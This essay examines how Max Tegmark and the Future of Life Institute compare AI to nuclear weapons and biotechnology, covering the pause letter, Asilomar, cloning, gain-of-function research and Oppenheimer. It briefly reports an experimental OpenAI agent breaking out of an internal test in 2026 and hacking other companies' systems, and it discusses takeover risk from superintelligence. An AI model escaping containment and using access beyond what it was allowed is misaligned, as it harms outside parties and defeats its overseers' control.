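# Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute on nuclear and biotech comparisons for AI

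## What the Future of Life Institute compares AI to, and why

Max Tegmark, a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked mainly on cosmology before he turned his research group to AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. For about a decade, he and FLI have argued that AI governance should apply lessons from nuclear weapons and biology, and they have taken warnings, precedents and designs for institutions from both fields.

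FLI also campaigns on some of the things it compares AI to. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*, it held its launch event at MIT in May 2014 and has since worked for a UN ban on nuclear weapons, as well as on AI conferences and research grants. Its *About us* page groups AI, biotechnologies and nuclear technology as tools that could treat diseases or, if people manage them badly, push humanity towards extinction. FLI does not give all three equal effort. *Our mission* names advanced AI, militarised AI and nuclear war among its present priorities and lists bio-risk with its other topics. FLI's nuclear comparisons therefore draw partly on its own campaigning, while its biological ones rest mostly on what other people did decades earlier.

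### Learning from mistakes

Most of the comparisons start from the argument that people cannot safely learn to manage some technologies by making mistakes. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. Until now, he wrote, people had kept up by learning from mistakes. They invented fire and later fire alarms and extinguishers, and they invented the car and later driving schools, seat belts and airbags. He thought this approach would be inadequate for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, where the first try might be the only one. In *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, he said that with nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, "even a single mistake is unacceptable".

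Tegmark told VentureBeat that as technology advances from rocks and sticks to nuclear weapons, biotechnology and extremely powerful AI, it reaches a threshold past which mistakes are no longer acceptable. As an example, he said nobody would want the United States and Russia to start a nuclear war by accident tomorrow and then, thousands of mushroom clouds later, talk about learning from it.

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

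1. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and can correct them.
2. The worst error that a technology allows grows with the technology's power.
3. Past some level of power, the worst error is one from which nobody recovers.
4. Nuclear weapons are past that level, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks) would be too.
5. So people have to work out how superintelligence could go wrong before anyone builds it.

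Nuclear history is decent evidence for the first three steps and for half of the fourth. It cannot show that superintelligence would be past the threshold, so Tegmark needs a separate argument for that. He gave one to Scientific American, in *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. An engineer about to flood a valley for a hydroelectric plant finds an anthill there. The engineer has nothing against ants, but the ants lose because their goals differ from those of someone more powerful. Whether AI would be in the engineer's position relative to people depends on facts about AI, not on facts about nuclear weapons.

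The word "mistake" is also a problem, because some mistakes are survivable. Nuclear-armed states have made many, including false alarms of incoming attack, without destroying the world. Tegmark's favourite example of "safety engineering", his alternative to learning from mistakes, is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, before which NASA thought systematically through everything that could go wrong. But NASA had learned some of what could go wrong from a launch-pad fire in January 1967, which killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 and led engineers to redesign the capsule. Tegmark himself treats small failures as lessons. After an experimental OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test in 2026 and hacked into other companies' systems, he told Democracy Now!, in *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, that the incident had done no enormous harm and was a "canary in the coal mine".

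A more careful version of the argument would let people keep learning from small mistakes and rule out only those that nobody would survive. That version seems right, but nobody knows yet whether the small failures of today's AI are similar enough to an unsurvivable one for people to learn from them how to prevent it.

The argument also doesn't settle how much restraint to ask for. In 2017 Tegmark drew fairly mild conclusions from it: more safety research, a ban on autonomous weapons, and a fair division of the wealth that AI produces. He said of stopping technology, "I think it's impossible" (PRI, 2017). In March 2023 FLI published the pause letter, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. This did not contradict his earlier position, because a temporary halt to one kind of training is much less than stopping technology. He reached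 both positions from the same premises, but his view of how fast AI was moving had changed in between.

### Danger, restraint and institutions

When Tegmark or FLI compares AI with an older technology, the comparison may support any of three claims, and listeners can easily take evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

The claim may be about danger. In the same 2015 Scientific American conversation, Tegmark said that in 1925 it would have been hard to explain the danger of nuclear weapons to anyone, since they were only an idea, and that AI was now at that stage. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a technology poses no danger because no one has built it yet, but it does not show that the danger is real, because plenty of alarming ideas from 1925 never came to anything.

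The nuclear comparison may be meant to show that restraint is possible. Tegmark told Democracy Now! that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the American president Jimmy Carter had little trust in each other but still struck nuclear deals, because neither wanted a nuclear war. He expects the United States and China to do the same over AI. The example is weaker than he made it sound. Carter and Brezhnev signed one major arms treaty, SALT II, in 1979, and the US Senate never ratified it, though both governments broadly kept to its limits for some years. The example does show that distrustful rivals can bargain once both fear the same outcome, but the argument still needs evidence that Washington and Beijing fear the same outcome from AI.

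The comparison may also be a claim that a particular institution would work. In 2023 Tegmark told TIME that governments should "follow biotech's example" and set up an AI version of the FDA, the US agency that must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Anyone making this claim accepts that AI is dangerous and that states are willing to act, so the claim depends on whether the tests would catch the harm. The OpenAI agent of 2026 is a difficult case for the proposal because it did its hacking during the company's own experiment, before there was a product to approve.

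The FDA also fits badly with Tegmark's argument about mistakes. In *What it means to be raised by AI*, he told Masters of Scale that a company in the 1800s sold American parents a soothing syrup containing so much opioid that many babies died, and that anger over such cases eventually created the political will for a regulator. People therefore built his model institution by learning from mistakes, which he says is too dangerous with AI. He could reasonably reply that people can now copy the FDA without repeating the deaths, but copying it would not create the political will that those deaths produced.

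In the 2016 essay, Tegmark explained why good intentions are not enough by borrowing a point from Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who sits on FLI's board. Tallinn's point is that people get stuck in what game theorists call a bad Nash equilibrium, where everyone follows their own incentives and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If so, a careful laboratory cannot fix the problem alone, which is why Tegmark keeps returning to treaties and regulators.

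### The historical cases

Three pieces of history come up again and again in these comparisons.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. They tested one bomb, in the Trinity test, in New Mexico in July 1945, and within a month American aircraft had dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

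The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes that technology and inspects civilian programmes to check that nobody diverts material into bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; all four have nuclear weapons.

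The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

The two treaties differ most in verification, or how each party checks that the others are complying. A state that wants a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. The ingredients of a biological weapon are much harder to tell apart from the contents of an ordinary laboratory.

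### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

FLI had to deal with this difference early on. In July 2015 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI had helped organise it and that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed. The total later reached 34,378, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*.

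The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) calls for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets beyond meaningful human control. The ban would cover weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for people who fit a description, but not cruise missiles or drones with a human pilot. To convey the stakes, the letter repeats a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. It uses chemistry and biology as models of restraint. It says that most chemists and biologists have no interest in making chemical or biological weapons and have supported the agreements that prohibit them, and that most AI researchers feel the same way about AI weapons.

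The signatories then pointed out where the nuclear comparison fails: "Unlike nuclear weapons, they require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". They drew the conclusion that such weapons would become cheap and spread everywhere, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", unless states banned them before an arms race began. A ban of this sort has little for an IAEA-style inspector to count, so it has to lean on the refusal of scientists to take part and on public disgust. (The point is about small weapons. Training the largest AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and current treaty proposals try to make use of that.)

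Tegmark told VentureBeat that he thinks disgust explains why there have been no spectacular attacks with biological weapons, even though they are fairly cheap to build. People do not want to work on them, and no investor would pay for them. He accepted that a lone builder might still make a few autonomous weapons, but he feared that a great power would mass-produce them and terrorists would then find them on the black market.

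His evidence for the strength of the stigma is mixed. He said that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had voluntarily given up some chemical weapons because the disgust was so strong. But Syria gave them up in 2013 and 2014 after the United States threatened air strikes, and international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. The Soviet germ programme also makes it hard to accept the signatories' statement that the agreements had "successfully prohibited" these weapons. The agreements did make such weapons rare and shameful, which is valuable, though less so than a prohibition that everyone obeys. Military usefulness is a harder problem for the comparison. Generals who saw little value in germ weapons lost little by renouncing them, but many armed forces plainly want autonomous weapons.

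Critics said as much at the time. Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark (2015) reported this in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, when he, Russell and Walsh published a reply. FLI continued to campaign, and in November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones that campaigners screened at a UN weapons meeting in Geneva. In September 2026 ministers at a forum that FLI co-sponsored were still calling on states to begin treaty negotiations. Eleven years without a treaty is discouraging but does not prove much, since states banned the use of germ weapons in 1925 and did not agree to ban their possession until 1972.

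### The 2017 campaign for a nuclear ban

FLI also applied the model of biology to nuclear weapons. Scientific American's *Why 3,000 Scientists Think Nuclear Arsenals Make Us Less Safe* recounts that in late 2016, 123 states voted to open talks on a ban in the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto. FLI gathered signatures for its *UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons Open Letter* for the start of those talks on 27 March 2017. The signatories wrote that scientists bear a special responsibility for nuclear weapons because scientists invented them. They warned that war could start by mistake, miscalculation or terrorist provocation, and that "never-ending luck" was no strategy. They hoped a treaty would stigmatise nuclear arms as earlier treaties had stigmatised biological and chemical ones.

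More than 3,700 scientists from 100 countries signed, and FLI showed the UN delegates a five-minute video of prominent supporters, according to Kumar (2017), in *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*. FLI also co-sponsored a conference at MIT that spring on reducing the nuclear threat. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Nuclear Ban Treaty. Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works for disarmament, welcomed the treaty in its *Statement on the opening for signature of the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017) as a path to the disarmament that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls for.

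None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks. Supporters wanted the ban to add to the stigma and did not expect it to disarm anyone overnight. As a precedent for AI, though, it shows states renouncing a weapon that none of them had. The equivalent would be a ban on superintelligence agreed only by countries that have no company capable of building it.

FLI's use of nuclear history has also shifted. In 2017 it argued that states had failed to bring nuclear weapons under control and that biology's example might help them do so. By 2026 Tegmark was citing nuclear diplomacy as proof that rivals can agree. The two views are compatible, since the superpowers limited their arsenals but still left the world exposed to an accidental war. However, the later view makes nuclear governance sound much more successful than the 2017 signatories thought it was.

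### AI inside nuclear command

FLI also campaigns on a separate concern, that armed forces might put AI into the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and help leaders decide how to respond. In July 2023 it released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which the United States and China do this with disastrous results. Tegmark told TIME that AI could drive a crisis faster than people could assess it or calm it down. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing systems are enough to raise the risk, by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

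Others think the popular version of this fear is misplaced. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader will let a machine make the most important decision of a lifetime. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in late 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The essay still sees a danger for the people who decide, because manoeuvring missiles that rely on AI could cut the time they have to judge an attack from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) proposes that all nuclear-armed states join the agreement on launch decisions.

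Someone can hold any of these views and still find the comparison between AI and the bomb absurd, because the views are about how AI affects nuclear weapons, not whether it resembles them. For the same reason, the agreement between Biden and Xi is weak evidence that their countries could agree to limit AI itself. It also required them to give up very little. AI Frontiers says the deal was easy because neither leader would ever have considered letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

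## Recombinant DNA, cloning and the 2023 call for a pause

FLI took all the precedents for its best-known request from biology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its open letter, called on every AI lab to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Work on existing systems could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors. The protocols were to be strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

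The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Six months was too short to finish all this, as FLI acknowledged nine days later in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but it hoped a pause would at least channel the political will to begin.

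Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Some early names were false, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed on someone sharing the letter before it was ready. FLI counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in 2026.

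The signatories wrote that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies, and footnote 5 lists human cloning, human germline modification (genetic changes that children inherit), gain-of-function research (which gives viruses and other microbes new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them) and eugenics as examples. They mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor a treaty. They quoted the Asilomar AI Principles, which FLI had coordinated in 2017, but did not mention the 1975 Asilomar conference that inspired the name. FLI discussed that conference in its FAQ, in answer to whether anyone had done something like this before. By its account, scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA "in the 60's and 70's" because of possible hazards. FLI said the conference then let scientists and government experts prohibit some experiments and write safety rules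 for the rest, and that huge progress followed.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Biologists were therefore comparing their own work to the bomb decades before FLI compared AI to it.

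Mertz dropped the experiment. Berg's laboratory made the hybrid molecule but never put it into a living cell, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and their colleagues went ahead with genes that seemed safer. By the end of 1973 they had copied antibiotic-resistance genes and then frog genes inside *E. coli*, using a method so simple that it alarmed other biologists.

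In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before linking other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They called for an international meeting early the next year, and admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

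Not everyone thought caution was worthwhile. At an earlier meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian's *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), some Europeans suspected the Americans of publishing their first results and then shutting everyone else out. Still, scientists everywhere kept to the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

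The moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out their main principle, that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. For minimal risk, laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench would be enough. For high risk, they wanted airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. They also recommended using bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory, as a biological barrier. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous microbes or with toxin genes.

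The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the American work, turned this into guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the matter. The guidelines lack the force of regulation, but an institution that takes any federal money for recombinant DNA research must follow them in all such research, as *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains.

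NIH released looser guidelines in December 1978, which shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions. Experience had suggested that the dangers were small, and in a later European test on mouse cells, no recombinant molecule was as infective as the viral DNA it carried. International competition also favored looser rules. In 1977 French authorities approved an experiment with viral DNA at a lower level of containment than NIH required, and a European adviser told an NIH hearing that the American rules were too strict. The *New York Times* then reported that scientists in Europe were already doing studies that the United States still barred. Historians cannot easily tell how much of the loosening came from evidence and how much from fear of falling behind.

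FLI's summary is broadly right, but it overstates the scope of the halt and the power of the conference. Nobody made recombinant DNA in the 1960s. Scientists deferred only two types of experiment, and Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The participants at Asilomar had no power to prohibit anything; NIH later supplied that power through its grants. The summary's most important omission is that the rules were later loosened. The danger turned out to be small, so the case is good evidence that researchers can restrain themselves, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. An opponent of the pause could call it a false alarm. FLI could fairly answer that nobody could have known this in 1974 and that waiting seven months did little harm.

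### Cloning, edited babies, dangerous viruses and eugenics

Of the precedents in the footnote, restraint has held best on human cloning. Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997, and within weeks President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people. The Council of Europe opened a treaty against it in 1998, and Britain outlawed it in 2001. Members of the United Nations tried to write a global treaty but disagreed over whether to forbid cloning embryos for research as well, and in 2005 they settled for a nonbinding declaration. The United States still has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has ever shown proof of a cloned baby. The law has too many gaps to be the whole reason. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and few people have much use for a cloned child, whereas companies see enormous uses for a better AI model.

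A European convention of 1997 forbids germline editing in the countries that joined, and Chinese health ministry rules of 2003 forbade it in fertility clinics. Since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the FDA from considering trials of it. According to Blue and Hogan's *Getting democracy wrong* (2024), Berg helped organise a 2015 meeting on the subject in the style of the 1975 conference. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China then made such work an explicit crime.

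The ban kept the practice rare, and the one scientist known to have defied it went to prison. The failure was bad but limited to three children. Tegmark's argument about mistakes sets a much higher standard because it allows none, and a ban that punishes the first offender afterwards cannot meet it.

The pauses in gain-of-function research most closely match what FLI asked for, a temporary halt to allow time to write rules. In 2011 two teams made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This pause covered only federal money, so a private or foreign laboratory could carry on. The government lifted it in December 2017, once it had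 a review process for the riskiest proposals, more than five years before FLI cited the pause. President Donald Trump ordered another in May 2025.

Eugenics hardly belongs on the list. It was a doctrine about who should have children, not a technology, and governments gave it up after learning from the terrible harm it had done rather than as a precaution. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised several hundred thousand.

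### Whether the biologists' restraint could carry over

In one respect, a pause looked easier for AI in 2023 than for recombinant DNA in 1974, despite the common objection that the earlier pause was easy because so few people could do the work. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that scientists at two American academic laboratories had developed the recombinant DNA technique. But the 1973 method was cheap and spreading, while only a handful of companies could train anything beyond GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute made that point about AI in its FAQ, saying that its request concerned "a very small pool of actors".

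A better objection concerns money, because nobody was yet selling a product in 1975. Industry was curious, and scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle came to Asilomar, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to make insulin in bacteria, and compliance with safety rules soon slipped. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified, and Yi writes that they kept working with the results after they discovered the breach. An observer in Boyer's laboratory thought it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech built an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover.

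In 2023 the AI companies already had customers and billions of dollars from investors. NIH could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's grant, but no public agency had paid for GPT-4. FLI replied that the companies probably wanted a pause too but felt unable to take one alone, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. That may have been true of some companies, but it leaves open who would make the others join.

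Critics of the 1975 conference also doubt that it deserves imitation. At the opening session the biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, ruled out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but decided against it. The narrow agenda left out a real danger, as the Soviet germ weapons programme went on to engineer bacteria that resist antibiotics, the kind of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's legacy is self-regulation by scientists, more than any particular rule. Blue and Hogan argue that FLI copied the model's faults by holding an invitation-only conference in 2017 and then calling for a pause in which experts would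 write the rules. They add that by 2000 a follow-up meeting attended by many of the original organisers had concluded that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commerce had given scientists conflicts of interest.

Berg defended the conference by arguing that it succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. That is probably why it reached agreement in four days. FLI took the opposite approach to subject matter. Its signatories asked about propaganda, lost jobs and control of civilisation, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide such things. The criticism is stronger when applied to procedure. FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign.

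The request was also vaguer than the 1974 letter, which was clear enough for a biologist to tell whether it covered a planned experiment. FLI had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so nobody could tell which systems the pause covered. Kahn pointed out that FLI had also not said how anyone would verify a pause. FLI answered that researchers mostly regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. This was sensible, and the United States and the European Union soon wrote computation thresholds into their rules. But OpenAI had not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so in March 2023 outsiders did not know what the threshold was.

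The letter drew sharp criticism from researchers whose work it cited. Its first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected that those harms were the concentration of power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems, and had never been about "too powerful A.I." Bender and her co-authors then published a joint statement accusing FLI of neglecting harms that AI was already causing. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argued that the letter fed hype and would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

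FLI denied that it had to choose. It listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among its concerns and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and other rules on present systems. Several of the letter's proposals, such as liability and watermarking, would help with present harms. The pause itself would have done little about them, because it left every existing product on sale. Bender's objection is therefore stronger against the pause than against the letter's other proposals, though the pause was what most people heard about.

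### What the companies did

No lab paused in 2023. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had incorporated his own AI company two weeks before the date on the letter, and it released a chatbot that November. When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). A year after the letter, FLI's executive director, Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that if anything the companies had sped up.

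Aguirre did count some progress: an executive order on AI from President Joe Biden, a summit in Britain where 28 countries promised to cooperate on safety, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this FLI caused, and the European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. FLI's own view of the companies changed most. Researchers had largely governed themselves in the 1975 example, but Aguirre concluded that outsiders would have to impose safety on AI companies, citing aviation regulators and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

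The nearest thing to a voluntary pause came more than three years after the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments continued. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, so he was acting before any proven harm, as the biologists of 1974 had, but unlike them he was acting for one company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Even if that estimate is several times too low, the delay gives anyone outside Anthropic very little extra time, though it may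 still be useful to the company's own safety staff.

A joint pause would achieve more, but American companies that agree to one may be breaking competition law. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Berg and his colleagues did not have this worry because they were mostly university scientists with nothing to sell. The suit may well fail, because public statements in favour of slowing down are not obviously an agreement. It still gives company lawyers a reason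 to advise against the kind of joint pause that FLI first requested. A government moratorium, FLI's fallback in 2023, would not depend on competitors agreeing.

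## The atomic bomb, Oppenheimer and the odds of catastrophe

The biologists of 1974 put off their experiments before anyone was harmed, whereas the physicists who objected to dropping the atomic bomb did so when it was almost ready, and they failed. Tegmark and FLI have used the physicists' story to ask what people who build a dangerous technology owe to everyone else. Tegmark also cites the supposed odds that the first bomb test would destroy the world, and he wants AI companies to calculate an equivalent for AI.

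### The "Oppenheimer moment"

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. In 2023 Christopher Nolan, who directed the film *Oppenheimer*, said he had spoken to AI scientists who were having an "Oppenheimer moment". Gardels writes in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI* that they feared the destructive potential of what they had made.

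Tegmark uses the phrase differently. In *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, he told Pillay (2025) that many heads of AI companies now face such a moment, and he pointed to a scene in the film in which military authorities take the bomb away from the scientists. He said that the builders in that scene realise they are "losing control over their creation", and that some chief executives are beginning to feel the same.

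The scene fits Tegmark's worry that a government could take over an AI company, since the scientists lost the bomb to an army that kept it firmly under control. The scene can't illustrate his larger fear, that nobody would control superintelligence, because the bomb had no aims of its own.

Gardels describes another Oppenheimer moment. Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in the 1950s after opposing the hydrogen bomb and calling for cooperation with other countries, including adversaries. Gardels worried that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had urged Chinese AI scientists to collaborate on governing AI, might one day face similar hostility in Washington.

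*Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, written by a US legislator for Scientific American, draws a simpler moral. It argues that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and raced to build more bombs, and should not repeat the mistake with AI. This is fair to the Oppenheimer of the late 1940s. But he is a poor example of a scientist who spoke up in time. In June 1945 he was one of four physicists who advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan, and he discouraged colleagues at Los Alamos from circulating a petition against its use.

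### The Franck Report and the Szilárd petition

Nine days after FLI published the pause letter, Akhil (2023) gave better examples in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, recalling two protests by Manhattan Project scientists.

On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any later agreement to control atomic weapons. The committee suggested first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. In July Leo Szilárd, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, drafted a petition to President Harry Truman, and about 70 scientists signed the final version. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had still refused to surrender.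 Akhil describes both groups as asking that the bomb not be used to force a surrender, which is more than Szilárd's signatories asked.

Neither protest changed the decision. Oppenheimer and the other three advisers, including the physicist Arthur Compton, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The petition went up through army channels, and Truman probably never saw it. The Franck committee was right about the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Some of the Chicago scientists had more success after the war, when they helped win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States.

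These scientists foresaw the danger quite well, but it did little good. Akhil drew a similarly bleak lesson, asking readers how likely AI labs were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure and whether anyone could really reverse the technology's development. This was an odd question from FLI, which had just asked the labs to pause, but the difference in timing is a decent answer. By June 1945 the government had paid for the bomb and nearly finished it, while FLI was asking for a pause before anyone had built the systems it feared most.

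The comparison is also limited because wartime physicists were in a different position from AI company staff. The physicists worked in secret for a state at war, many of them out of fear of a German bomb, and could not take their case to the public. They could leave, but hardly any did. The best-known exception is Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme. AI company staff can resign and, within the limits of their contracts, tell a reporter why.

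Some people who work on AI despite thinking it could be catastrophic give weak reasons for staying. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) describes meeting a senior person at an AI startup who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Nielsen, a physicist who has worked on AI and once worked at Los Alamos, asked why anyone who believed that would work there, and was told "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". He calls this an unusually stark version of a conversation he has had several times. Others worry that a hostile country will get there first, as the physicists of 1942 did. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an interviewer in early 2025 that building too fast could cost humanity control, and that building too slowly could let authoritarian countries win.

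The difference makes AI staff more responsible than the physicists were, since they have more freedom and, in many cases, less of an excuse. It also makes stopping harder for them. Szilárd knew that one man would decide, while AI staff have to persuade several competing companies and perhaps more than one government. FLI's August 2026 newsletter reported that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown, many times the number who signed Szilárd's petition.

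### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

In 1942, three years before anyone tested a bomb, physicists on the project worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle), releasing energy:

N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 MeV

An MeV, or million electronvolts, is a tiny amount of energy by everyday standards but a huge amount for a single pair of atoms. Nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse only at extreme temperatures, and the middle of an atomic explosion is extremely hot. If the first fusion reactions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread around the world.

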